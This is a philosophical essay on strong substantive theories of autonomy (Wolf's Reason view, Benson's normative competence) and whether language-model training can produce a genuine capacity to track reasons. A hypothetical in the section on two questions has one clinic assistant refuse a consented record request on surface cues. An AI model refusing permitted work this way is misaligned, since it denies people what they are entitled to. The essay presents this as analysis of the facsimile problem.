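# Strong substantive autonomy as a target for training AI systems

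## What a strong substantive condition on autonomy is, and what training does to a model

A strong substantive condition on autonomy ties an agent's self-government to correct norms or values. An autonomous, or self-governing, agent acts on motives, reasons or values of its own. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". According to *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020), Greeks of the fifth century BCE seem to have used it mainly for city states that ruled themselves. This political sense still influences how people talk about personal autonomy.

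Most of the work discussed here concerns personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives, and not Kant's idea of imposing the moral law on oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for personal autonomy into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which cover whatever makes a desire or value a person's own. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy also requires the ability to tell what is actually good, or which norms actually apply, and to act accordingly.

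The disagreement matters for AI because developers train language models to give morally acceptable answers, and a model might give them without being able to recognise anything about right and wrong. Whether such a model falls short depends on exactly what the further requirement is and on what training does to the model.

### The Deferential Wife

On a procedural theory, autonomy depends on how an agent forms or endorses values, whatever their content. A substantive theory builds some normative standard into the conditions of autonomy. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, one of the "hard cases" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She moves to a new city for his job and treats the friendships she leaves behind as insignificant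 by comparison. He does not defer to her on other matters. In Hill's telling, she seldom develops interests, values or ideals of her own, and she ranks any she has below his. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to live this way.

The woman in Hill's story can count as autonomous on several procedural theories. For Harry Frankfurt, a preference is autonomous if the agent wholeheartedly identifies with it, and Andrea Westlund observes that Hill's character seems to have no mixed feelings about hers. Gerald Dworkin's definition requires a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order values, free of coercion and manipulation. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) treats this definition as the classic statement of this kind of view, and nothing in Hill's story rules out that her character meets it.

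John Christman instead judges whether a desire is the agent's own by its history. It is her own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. A woman who grew up expecting to serve a husband might look back and find nothing in her upbringing to resist. Paul Benson raised a similar objection to Christman, arguing that people absorb some norms so deeply that knowing how they acquired them would prompt no resistance. For Marilyn Friedman, a subservient woman can meet the threshold for autonomy if her subservience reflects her deepest commitments, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects the norms behind it.

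Procedural theorists have reason to accept such results. People can govern themselves badly, so counting only good choices as autonomous confuses governing oneself with governing oneself well. Neutrality about the content of choices also protects people from anyone who would override a choice by claiming that no autonomous person could have made it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, treats autonomy as something that happens over time and into the future, and argues that this helps show how deference and autonomy can be compatible.

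Critics think the procedural verdict misses what is wrong. Hill himself thinks the wife makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as an equal. Susan Babbitt argues that even full information and flawless reasoning would not lead her to the life in her interest, because servility is part of her sense of who she is, and that she would need something closer to a conversion. Knutzen objects more generally that procedural theorists seem to treat information about facts as important for autonomy and information about values as unimportant, for no good reason.

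Other philosophers ask what she is able to recognise, which an onlooker might not be able to tell. If she can see that her interests count as much as her husband's, and can act on that, but still defers to him, she has the relevant ability and is using it badly. But if her upbringing has left her unable to see it, she lacks something that self-government needs, however sincerely she endorses her life.

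Susan Wolf's Reason view and Benson's early account of normative competence both belong to this family. Wolf holds that the freedom needed for responsibility is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Normative competence, in Benson's account, is the ability to recognise the norms or reasons that apply to one's conduct and to act accordingly. Both wrote about freedom, but writers on autonomy have adopted their accounts as models.

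### What "strong" means

Philosophers commonly divide substantive theories into strong and weak ones, but disagree about where these capacity views belong. In 2005 Benson reserved "strong" for theories that place "direct normative constraints" on what people can autonomously prefer or value. A theory on which nobody can autonomously choose slavery is strong in that sense, but one that requires only competence is not, since competent people "can choose what is unreasonable or wrong or value what is bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives follows Benson's usage, so it does not count Wolf's view or Benson's own early view as strong.

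Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar give an earlier definition in the introduction to their collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). In the passage quoted in Charles's *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory* (2006), strong theories require "specific contents of the autonomous preferences of agents", while weak theories add further necessary conditions that constrain those contents. Read literally, a theory that requires an ability would seem to count as weak. Charles nonetheless lists Wolf among the strong theorists and uses Benson's early account as the main example of a strong theory.

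Charles also explains why the label fits Benson badly. Benson's early account rules out the belief behind a choice but not the choice itself, so a woman can autonomously do something, but not for certain reasons. Charles would prefer to call such theories "nonsubjective", since they appeal to something beyond the agent's own perspective.

Other sources also use the broad grouping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both Wolf's account and Benson's early ones as strong substantive. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, reports that in 2000 Stoljar offered normative competence as part of a strongly substantive theory, although Stoljar also wrote the encyclopedia entry that keeps the two apart. Mackenzie (2019), in *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*, a Spanish translation of a 2008 article, counts as strong both theories that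 restrict an agent's beliefs and values and theories that require a certain social standing. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, finds even the wider contrast between content-neutral and substantive accounts "riddled with confusion and ambiguities".

Knutzen's terms, direct and indirect constraints, are clearer. A direct constraint limits what an agent can autonomously choose, while an indirect constraint concerns the attitudes or abilities behind the choice. Knutzen's example is Adam and Eve. Under one theory, they are autonomous only as long as they do not eat the fruit of one particular tree. Under another, they may eat it or not, but they must be able to appreciate the reasons that bear on their choices. It is hard to say which theory is stronger, because the second requires more of the agent but does not rule out any act.

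From here on, "strong substantive condition" means any requirement that ties autonomy to correct norms or values, whether through what the agent chooses or through what the agent is able to recognise. It excludes requirements of self-respect or self-trust, which Knutzen's "indirect" includes. A "direct" condition concerns the agent's choices, and an "indirect" one concerns its ability to recognise correct norms or values. The difference is important for AI because an observer can compare a model's choices with a list of permitted ones, and training can push the choices toward that list, but the ability behind the choices is harder to observe and to train.

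### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions or more. Developers train a model in stages by adjusting these numbers.

In pretraining the parameters start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the penalty, or loss, is

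L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token and the sum runs over the passage. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty for it is about 0.7 (in natural logarithms). At one in a hundred it is about 4.6. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens the model can reproduce grammar, facts, and much of what people have written about right and wrong, bad arguments included. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text and nothing about whether the text is right.

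Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers usually begin by having people or other models write good responses to sample requests. They then train the model to predict those responses, with much the same loss as before.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses and each one gets a score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. In one common arrangement, raters say which of two responses they prefer, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then use its scores in place of the raters' judgments. If x is the request, y the response and R(x, y) the score, the program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average of R, which makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Developers often also penalize the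 model for differing too much from the one they started with.

The training signal consists of the examples, labels, ratings and rewards that drive these adjustments. In the standard methods, the score depends on the request x and the response text y. If a model refuses a request, the computation that led to the refusal affects the score only through the text of the refusal. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can score that too, but it is also text. A rater can judge whether the reasoning is good but cannot tell from the text whether it actually produced the answer.

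The training signal also reflects what raters judge to be right, so when they approve of a mistaken answer, training rewards the mistake.

Every training adjustment alters a model's inner workings, in a direction that depends on how the model currently computes its answers. But two sets of inner workings receive the same average score if they give the same responses with the same probabilities to every training request. Which of them a model ends up with depends on other things, including its architecture, its starting parameters and the variety of its training examples. Developers could also compute a score from activity inside the model, though the standard methods do not.

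### Two questions about the result

An indirect condition like Wolf's or Benson's requires a tracking capacity. An agent with this capacity would judge and act differently if the relevant reasons were different, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Knutzen describes the human version as a capacity "to track and pursue what genuinely matters". Because the capacity is defined by what the agent would do if things were different, no list of past verdicts, however long, constitutes it. An agent who has it can still get things wrong, since competence, as Benson put it, lies "some distance short of perfect evaluative perception".

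Can the process just described produce a tracking capacity in a model, or only correct outputs? If it did produce one, could anyone detect the difference? The second question includes what researchers call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation by looking at outputs.

Suppose developers train two assistants for a medical clinic. Every training request for someone else's medical record lacks the patient's consent, and both assistants learn to refuse. Assistant A refuses because the patient has not consented. Assistant B refuses because the request mentions a record and another person's name. Throughout training, they give the same answers and get the same scores. When a new doctor later asks for a patient's record and attaches the patient's signed consent, Assistant A sends the record and Assistant B refuses.

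A tester who thought of that case would catch B. The developers could then add consent forms to the training requests, but B might learn to release records whenever the words "signed consent" appear, even if the patient's estranged husband signed the form.

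## Wolf's Reason view

Susan Wolf developed the Reason view in two papers and a book on moral responsibility, asking what must be true of people before anyone can fairly praise or blame them. In *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980), she argued that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are free even if they could not have done otherwise, whereas people who do wrong are free only if they could have. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), she added that responsible agents must be sane but need not have created themselves. She combined these arguments and named the position in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990).

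A faulty brake can be responsible for a crash in the sense of causing it. When we blame a driver, we also judge what Wolf calls "the moral quality of the individual herself", and we expose the driver to resentment and perhaps punishment. Wolf's term for this is "deep responsibility". Russell (2024) notes in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* that most of the free will debate is about deep responsibility, under various names.

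People usually excuse someone who acted under hypnosis, or who was too young to understand. These excuses suggest that responsible agents must control their behaviour and be able to take relevant considerations into account. Many people also feel that the control must be ultimate, so that nothing outside the agent has made the agent what it is. Wolf calls this demand the condition of autonomy, and it seems impossible to meet. Outside causes shape everyone's character, and a character without any cause would hardly be the agent's own doing either. A philosopher can keep the condition and conclude that nobody is responsible for anything, or drop it and explain what else separates responsible people from the rest.

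### What the Real Self View leaves out

Wolf uses "Real Self View" for theories that drop the condition, including Frankfurt's and Gary Watson's. On such a theory, people are responsible for what they do when they can govern their behaviour by their will and their will by their values (what they think good or supported by reason), wherever those values came from. Kleptomaniacs who wish they did not steal fail this test because the urge overrides their values.

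Wolf's counterexample to the Real Self View is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a role model and grows up to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes. He passes the Real Self View's test because his cruelty comes from his deepest ideals. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear that anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

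Wolf thinks JoJo's upbringing excuses him because it left him unable to tell right from wrong. The fact that he did not choose his values is not enough to excuse him, since kind people raised by kind parents did not choose theirs either. She borrows from the M'Naghten rule, a legal test under which defendants are sane if they know what they are doing and whether it is right or wrong. Her amended theory keeps the Real Self View's requirements and adds that the real self must be sane.

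Wolf uses "sane" in an unusual sense. JoJo counts as insane because he has mistaken values that he cannot help having and cannot correct, even though he has no delusions about ordinary facts and may be good at running a country. Wolf extends the point to people whose societies strongly encouraged what they did, such as slaveowners in the 1850s, Nazis in the 1930s and "many male chauvinists of our fathers' generation", and holds that they too are less than fully responsible.

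Wolf also objects that the Real Self View cannot explain why acting on one's values should matter so much. If that view were complete, blaming people would only be grading them as good or bad producers of acts, as a buyer grades fruit.

### Do people excuse JoJo?

Wolf expects readers to share her doubt about JoJo. David Faraci and David Shoemaker found that their students shared it only after a good deal of coaching, so they ran a survey to check. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), they gave students at Bowling Green State University one of three stories, with 30 students for each, and asked them to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7.

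The control story described JoJo as an evil dictator and didn't mention his childhood. The average rating was 5.8, and half the students gave him a 7. In a version close to Wolf's, where he grew up under his father in a country cut off from the world, the average fell to 4.77. This drop was statistically significant, but no student in that group found him entirely blameless. In the last version, JoJo also spent a year abroad at 21 and saw leaders treat their subjects with respect. The average was 4.93, not significantly different from the rating without the trip.

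The ratings count against Wolf's claim that JoJo's lack of responsibility is intuitively obvious. But they also offer her view some support, because the upbringing lowered the blame and a year among better examples did not restore it. That makes sense if the students thought JoJo could no longer learn from such examples. Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge this reading but prefer another, on which JoJo is partly to blame for not knowing that cruelty is wrong. They point out that his ignorance does not show that he is unable to know it.

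The survey results don't show which of these readings is right, since the researchers asked about blame but not about ability, and they wondered whether their sample was too small. Their distinction between ignorance and incapacity matters more than the numbers, because Wolf's condition concerns what JoJo is able to see, and a man who cannot see that torture is wrong may act exactly like one who has never bothered to consider it.

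### Why ultimate control asks too much

Wolf rejects what she calls the "Autonomy View", which brings back the requirement of ultimate control in response to the worry that the Real Self View requires too little. The name is confusing because "autonomy" here means much more than self-government in the ordinary sense. A woman who carefully examines and endorses her values would still not count as autonomous on this view if her upbringing explained why she had them.

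Wolf compares two agents who can both see what they have most reason to do and act on it. Only one is also autonomous in this demanding sense. Being guided by reason is not enough to make that agent autonomous, because people cannot help having the faculty of reason or being moved by it, so reason would be one more thing governing them that they did not create. The autonomous agent must therefore be able to choose "on no basis even when some basis is available". Wolf asks why anyone would want that extra power.

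Wolf's example is a woman who sees a boy drowning and dives in without stopping to deliberate. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have left him there. Being able to let him drown for no reason would not make her freer or more admirable, so Wolf concludes that responsibility does not depend on having that ability.

According to Allen's summary in *Freedom and Reason*, the 1980 paper also argues that a person whose interests did not determine their actions would always be liable to act against their deepest concerns, and would act in line with them only by luck.

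Defenders of ultimate control can reply with an argument from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid considered the saying that the Roman statesman Cato "was good because he could not be otherwise". Taken literally, he said, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Reid's complaint is about who deserves the credit, so pointing out that nobody would want the power to be wicked doesn't answer it. Wolf has to deny that credit requires self-creation, and many people will agree with her about the swimmer. Williams (2017) remarks in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* that it would be odd if an ability to do the right thing counted for less because it was totally reliable.

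### The ability that matters

The Reason view replaces the requirement of ultimate control with the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which Wolf also describes as the ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good". She uses "Reason", capitalized, to mean whatever faculties best help people form true beliefs and good values. JoJo can act on the reasons he accepts, but he cannot, in Wolf's phrase, "be governed by what reasons there are".

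An example that Allen takes from the 1980 paper shows why the words "for the right reasons" matter. One man gives generously to please his mother, and another because he has come to see that generosity is good. Their gifts may be identical, but only the second man deserves credit for being generous. He may be so committed that he could not refuse a friend in need, but he would act differently if there were better reasons to, for instance if the money would only harm the friend. So good people can have a tracking capacity even when, as Wolf accepts, they are unable to do otherwise.

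Wolf also holds that a generous man's upbringing and the goodness of generosity can both explain his conduct. Similarly, a pupil may say that seven plus five is twelve both because a teacher drilled her in addition and because the answer is correct. The drilling gave her the ability to get it right. A history of training therefore does not disqualify an agent on the Reason view, although whether training could give an AI model the capacity the view requires is a separate question.

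### How a theory of responsibility became a theory of autonomy

Writers on autonomy adopted Wolf's account "despite her explicit claim" that she was not modelling autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The same had happened to Frankfurt's account, which was about freedom of the will.

Frankfurt's theory probably explains much of this. It is a leading example of the Real Self View and also a leading procedural theory of autonomy, so a case that counts against it in one debate is easily carried over to the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives on autonomy, for example, Natalie Stoljar supposes that JoJo counts as autonomous on procedural theories because he endorses his desires in the appropriate way. She then presents Wolf as explaining that he is not autonomous because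 he cannot track what is right. According to the encyclopedia's main entry on autonomy, some philosophers already equate autonomy with a set of competences, including a general capacity to respond to reasons, and some connect it with moral and legal responsibility. *Freedom within Reason* (2005), Wolf's later summary of her book, appeared in a collection called *Personal Autonomy*, though it opens with the problem of free will.

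Getting from responsibility to autonomy takes an extra step, however. Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to people when it shows what they value, and they are accountable for it when others can fairly hold them to a demand and blame them for failing to meet it. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him, and Watson thinks this is a core kind of responsibility in its own right. If autonomy means acting on values of one's own, JoJo seems to have it. Anyone who denies this has to argue that people do not really govern themselves by values that no reason could lead them to correct. That is plausible, but Wolf did not need to defend it to argue that JoJo should not be blamed.

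Applying her condition to AI systems also raises a political problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under a substantive condition, the victims of an oppressive system can count as less autonomous than their oppressors, and so as less responsible and perhaps less entitled to a say in public decisions. Wolf's version can at least exclude oppressors too, since a slaveowner whose upbringing kept him from seeing that slavery is wrong also fails to meet it.

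### Rose and Tony

For Wolf, people are able to do something when they have the capacities, skills, talents and knowledge needed to do it and nothing prevents them from using these. A strong swimmer tied to a pier has the skill to rescue a drowning child but is not able to do it.

The ability to do the right thing involves recognising the right act and carrying it out. Wolf asks whether a wrongdoer could have known better and whether, knowing better, they could have acted better. An addict may know what to do but be unable to do it, while JoJo has trouble recognising the right act in the first place.

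It is not always clear which of these a person lacks. Allen thinks Wolf first described people from deprived backgrounds as not knowing that their actions were wrong, and later as unable to take other people's well-being as a motive. Someone with the second problem might know right from wrong but not care about it.

In *Freedom Within Reason*, a professor named Rose watches a film when she ought to be grading papers. She can recognise what she ought to do, she has the skills to do it, and nothing stops her, so she is mildly to blame. Tony, a character much like JoJo, also acts badly, but his upbringing has made him psychologically unable to choose otherwise, and Wolf holds that he is not fully responsible. Wolf's condition is indirect, in the sense introduced earlier, because an agent can meet it while doing the wrong thing, as Rose does.

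Causal determinism seems to remove this contrast. If the laws of physics and the distant past fix everything that happens, Rose could no more have graded the papers than Tony could have become kind. Wolf responds with a story in which God wants to create people whose psychology leaves their choices open. The best world containing such people happens to be made of matter that obeys deterministic laws, and Rose lives in it. It is physically impossible for her to grade the papers that evening, but her psychological history and all the psychological laws that apply to her are compatible with either choice. Wolf argues that this psychological openness is the kind that matters, and that there is no more reason to think Rose's body controls her than to think she controls her body.

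Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, find this unconvincing. They suspect that readers agree to blame Rose because so little is at stake, and ask them to consider a murderer who physically could not have avoided pulling the trigger. If blame requires that the murderer could have done the right thing, it is hard to see why only psychological obstacles should count. They also imagine God settling the physical facts first and fitting Rose's psychology to them. Her abilities would be the same, so God's priorities in the story cannot make her responsible. These objections seem to show that the story fails, although Wolf could still be right that only psychological obstacles excuse.

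R. Jay Wallace, who also bases responsibility on rational capacities, would avoid the problem by requiring only the general power to grasp moral reasons and act on them, whether or not the agent could have used it on a given occasion. We can reasonably expect a professional player to make an easy catch, even on the day the player drops the ball. This weaker requirement loses little for anyone interested mainly in whether an agent has the capacity, and only secondarily in whether to blame it for a particular act.

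### Praise without alternatives

Wolf's best-known claim is that blame requires the ability to do otherwise and praise does not. This follows from her single requirement for responsibility, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. People who do the right thing for the right reasons must have that ability, whether or not they could also have behaved badly. People who do wrong are responsible only if they had the ability and failed to use it, which means they could have done the right thing.

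Few philosophers have accepted this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* cites Wolf and Dana Nelkin as questioning a widespread assumption that praise and blame require the same capacities. Watson once wrote that, as far as he knew, they were the asymmetry's "sole adherents".

Fischer and Ravizza argue against it with two cases modelled on Frankfurt's examples. In "Hero", Martha sees a child struggling in the water and rescues her. Had Martha considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made her attempt the rescue anyway. In "Villain", Joe decides to push a child off a pier. Max, who also wants the child pushed, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to go through with it if he wavered. Joe pushes the child without wavering, so the device does nothing. Neither Martha nor Joe could have done otherwise, yet Martha seems to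 deserve praise and Joe blame. If so, neither praise nor blame requires the ability to do otherwise.

Wolf might reply that Joe's own psychology did not make his choice inevitable, so Joe does not count as psychologically determined. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the case so that Max implants in Joe an irresistible desire to push the child, which would take effect only if Joe began to have doubts. They argue that Wolf generalised from too narrow a set of examples. A kleptomaniac's compulsion removes the alternatives and also produces the theft, whereas Joe's implanted desire removes his alternatives but plays no part in what he does.

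They suggest a weaker asymmetry that might be true. Sometimes a factor that actually produces a good act and makes it inevitable leaves the agent praiseworthy, but no factor that does the same for a bad act leaves the agent blameworthy. This would not help Wolf much with determinism, since determinism might make every bad act inevitable in that way.

"Villain" is less of a problem for the rest of the Reason view. Readers blame Joe partly because they assume he can see that drowning a child is wrong. If he had grown up as JoJo did, it would be less clear that he is to blame, with or without the device. Fischer and Ravizza themselves later argue that people with addictions or kleptomania are exempt from responsibility because their rational powers are damaged, not because they lack an alternative as such.

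Nelkin defended the asymmetry in her 2011 book, using the principle that "ought" implies "can". If people are blameworthy for something, they ought not to have done it, which implies that they could have refrained. So people are blameworthy only for what they could have avoided. When someone ought to do a good act, the principle implies only that they could do it, not that they could have done something else.

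She also considers an argument from fairness. Blame can lead to harm, and it seems unfair to harm people who had no chance to avoid it, whereas nobody complains of having had no chance to behave badly and miss out on praise. Rosell (2014), reviewing the book in *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin*, answers that giving a student an undeserved A is as unfair as giving an undeserved F, and asks why luck should be allowed to affect praise and not blame. The argument from "ought implies can" does not depend on harm, so the comparison with grades does not undermine it. But "Villain" is a problem for that argument, because Nelkin has to say either that Joe is not blameworthy or that, despite Max's device, he could have refrained in the sense that matters.

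Another worry concerns the bad side of the asymmetry. In 1980 Wolf argued that people's psychology often does leave their choices open. Her evidence was that people with similar deprived backgrounds turn out differently, and that people act on whims and sometimes have equally good reasons for incompatible choices. Allen objects that this kind of openness is no basis for blame, because if a malicious thought popped into someone's head and led to a wicked act, that would look more like derangement than freedom.

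Russell argues that Rose did not choose her dispositions any more than JoJo chose his, and that she does not control how her capacities operate on a particular evening. She may have been short of sleep, under stress, or badly taught as a child. If every lapse has an explanation like these, every wrongdoer may have an excuse. This conclusion is harder to resist because Wolf allows that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees and that observers often cannot tell whether someone had it. Russell concludes that the Reason view fails if it is meant to make blame immune to luck, and that otherwise it had no need to make the ability to do otherwise a condition of blame.

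Russell would hold JoJo responsible. Unlike a young child or an animal, JoJo can understand other people's moral norms and why they react to him with horror. No argument will change his values, but he is still part of human ethical life. So Russell thinks understanding other people's values is enough for responsibility, even if one rejects them, while Wolf requires the ability to appreciate and be moved by the reasons behind them.

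Williams doubts Wolf's assumption that people who are less able to act well are less responsible when they act badly. That assumption implies that the people we most need to hold responsible are the least responsible. It is also hard to be sure that someone is unable to act well. Even a man raised as a racist might respond to some appeal to fairness or compassion, and the ideas behind such appeals are simple. Wolf could accept the implication, since people can restrain a dangerous man without blaming him. It is harder for her to answer the objection that inability is difficult to recognise, and she concedes that it is.

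### How much objectivity, and how much insight

The ability to act in accordance with the Good seems to require that the Good exists. Faraci and Shoemaker think Wolf's view is "too strongly realist" because, on her view, moral facts are part of the fabric of the world, and sane people can recognise these facts much as they recognise physical objects. They contrast this with contractualism, according to which what is right depends on what reasonable people would agree to.

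In *Freedom Within Reason* Wolf describes her assumptions as quite weak. She assumes that some value judgments are better than others by standards that are neither arbitrary nor up to the individual. Contractualism seems to provide such standards, because reasonable people would not agree to allow torture on a whim, and JoJo is mistaken about that whether or not wrongness exists independently of what people think. The objection that Wolf relies on realism therefore seems weaker against the book than against the wording of the 1987 paper.

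Fischer and Ravizza describe how Wolf treats two positions that deny such standards. Nihilists hold that nothing is objectively good. Wolf thinks their outlook is deeply at odds with hers but strictly compatible with it. If there is no Good to recognise, the Reason view requires only the ability to recognise what is true. Praise and blame then lose their basis, and only a thin notion of responsibility as self-expression remains. Conceptual subjectivists allow that there may be a Good but deny that anyone can recognise it, so they hold that no moral judgment is more correct than any other. They have to conclude that the Reason view is false or that the idea of responsibility is incoherent.

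Wolf favours what she calls normative pluralism. Reason rules out some values but does not settle the choice among the rest, even given a community's conventions and the details of a person's situation. Suppose a woman must choose between a job abroad and staying near her ageing father. There may be no single right answer, and two equally perceptive people could choose differently. For Wolf, a responsible agent must be able to appreciate the reasons on each side and to form better values rather than worse ones "just insofar as there are better and worse choices". Disagreement with a list of approved answers is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks this ability, unless the agent is defending something that no reasonable set of values allows, as JoJo does.

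This makes Wolf's view more permissive than it sounds in Stoljar's summary, where the agent must track objective moral reasons. It still requires the agent to be sensitive to whatever reasons there are, while Benson's early account ties normative competence to the norms of a particular domain.

Nobody appreciates every reason that bears on a choice, and Wolf does not require it. She asks how extensive, deep and clear an agent's view of the reasons has to be, and answers that people want "enough freedom and responsibility to satisfy the purposes and interests at hand". The threshold therefore depends on what is at issue. A teenager may understand enough about honesty to deserve blame for lying to a friend, but too little about money to deserve much blame for giving that friend ruinous financial advice. Wolf offers no general measure of how much insight is enough, so anyone who applies her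 condition first has to decide what they want to hold the agent responsible for.

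## Benson's early account of normative competence

Like Wolf, Paul Benson came to autonomy through the free will debate. In his 1984 dissertation he argued that people who act freely are able to do otherwise, but that this ability cannot be what makes their actions free, because anyone who acts intentionally has it. A toddler who deliberately knocks over a tower of bricks could have left it standing, but few people would call her a free agent in any sense that matters for praise or blame. According to the abstract on *Paul Benson*, his page in the online directory PhilPeople, Benson proposed looking instead at people's ability to criticise possible actions by the standards that apply to them.

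The dissertation set two conditions on free action. Free agents must competently criticise what they do, or at least have control over their failure to criticise it. They must also control whether they act, meaning that their conduct would change if critical reflection led them to certain practical judgments. The second condition has to allow for weakness of will, as when someone takes another slice of cake against her better judgment. Benson's solution was that weak-willed acts are necessarily exceptions in someone whose judgments generally control what she does, whereas a compulsive eater's judgments lack that general control.

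Benson developed his view in *Freedom and Value* (1987), *Feminist Second Thoughts about Free Agency* (1990) and *Autonomy and Oppressive Socialization* (1991).

### Awareness, appreciation and skill

In a passage from the 1990 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson describes normative competence as "an array of abilities". Competent agents are aware of the standards that apply to them, appreciate those standards, and can bring them to bear on their options.

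Suppose a teacher is writing a job reference for a likeable student who once copied an essay. She needs to know that a referee owes honesty to the employer as well as support to the student. She also needs to understand why honesty matters here, or she may think it is enough to leave out the copied essay and write nothing false. Even then, she could write a bad letter if she misjudges how much one old offence matters for this job.

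Benson thought that freedom depends on these abilities because its core is "the power of our actions to reveal who we are" when other people might assess them. If a tourist wears her shoes into a shrine without knowing the custom, her act reveals nothing about her respect for the worshippers, but the same act by someone who knows the custom reveals a good deal.

Benson saw this kind of freedom as relational. A competent agent's conduct shows other people something about her. What she has to be competent in depends on the standards of people and institutions she has ties with, such as her family, friends, colleagues and neighbours.

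### Whether competence means getting it right

In the encyclopedia entry, Natalie Stoljar reads Benson as requiring, unlike Wolf, only competence with the norms of a particular domain. On this reading, a surgeon could be competent in the norms of medical ethics but incompetent in those of friendship, and Wolf's JoJo might be highly competent in the norms of his father's court.

Benson's words mostly support Stoljar. His 1990 definition doesn't mention objective morality, and he ties the content of competence to "the particular norms or standards" by which someone is judging an agent's freedom. But he also calls those standards "applicable", a word that already appears in the abstract of his dissertation, and a standard can apply to a woman in two senses: the people around her judge her by it, or she has good reason to live by it. Benson later remarks that competence falls short of perfect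 evaluative perception, so he seems to assume that there is something to perceive. Stoljar's contrast therefore fits the wording of the 1990 paper, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Benson was content with whatever norms happened to prevail.

In the 1990 paper, Benson observed that many of the norms women face in a sexist society trivialise their contributions and deny them dignity. A woman who got better at applying those norms would get better at belittling herself, so free agency would look to women like "a self-destructive goal". Benson suggested that women develop alternative norms together, through grassroots activities such as consciousness-raising.

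### The student without "the right look"

The 1991 paper describes an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life. She regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money straightening or curling her hair, improving her make-up, and hardening or softening her body.

Benson used the example of a woman who follows the fashion industry's norms against Christman's procedural theory, but it is just as much a problem for his own. She seems fully competent by those norms, since she knows them, takes them seriously and applies them to herself in detail. Yet Benson says oppressive socialisation has damaged her autonomy. If she lacks competence, it must be by some other standard, and Stoljar asks where Benson can find one.

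If competence means competence with local norms, the student has it, and the theory cannot explain what is wrong. It even implies that she becomes more competent as she absorbs more of those norms. If competence means recognising norms that hold regardless of what people around her accept, the theory can explain the damage, because her looks do not determine her worth and she cannot see that. But then Benson has to defend the claim that some norms are correct whatever people think, and his view becomes hard to distinguish from Wolf's.

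A consciousness-raising group of women who reject the fashion industry's norms would give the student a second standard that real people hold. But if she has never met such women, it is not the standard of anyone she has ties with. If she has met them, she has two sets of norms and needs a reason to prefer one. The group's agreement cannot be that reason, because the industry's norms also have plenty of support, as do those of online groups whose members encourage one another to starve.

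The student might instead find a standard among her own values. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, defends Christman by pointing out that a partly indoctrinated person can test the suspect norms against the rest of what she believes. The student presumably doesn't choose her friends by their hair, and she knows that her professors don't grade her essays by her figure. She could notice this and wonder why her looks should determine her own worth. But she could also remove the inconsistency by starting to judge her friends by their hair. Killmister accepts that norms a person has reconciled with the rest of her outlook have plausibly become her own.

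Benson's requirement of appreciation may help more. A person who appreciates a standard understands what it is for and where it stops mattering. The student treats a commercial ideal of beauty as a measure of her worth as a person, so she seems to misunderstand the standard, however skilfully she applies it. But calling this a misunderstanding assumes that personal worth does not depend on looks. Counting the student as less than competent therefore seems to require some independent standard, though the modest kind that Wolf assumes would be enough.

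### Why Benson changed his view

Benson revised the account in *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994), where his main example is an excitable, imaginative woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, treats her personality as a sign of mental instability. Medical opinion supports him, so she has what look like good reasons to believe him, and she gradually loses confidence in herself. She can still reason critically, but Benson thinks she lacks free agency because she no longer regards herself as worthy to act. If he is right, the intellectual abilities in his earlier account are not sufficient for autonomy.

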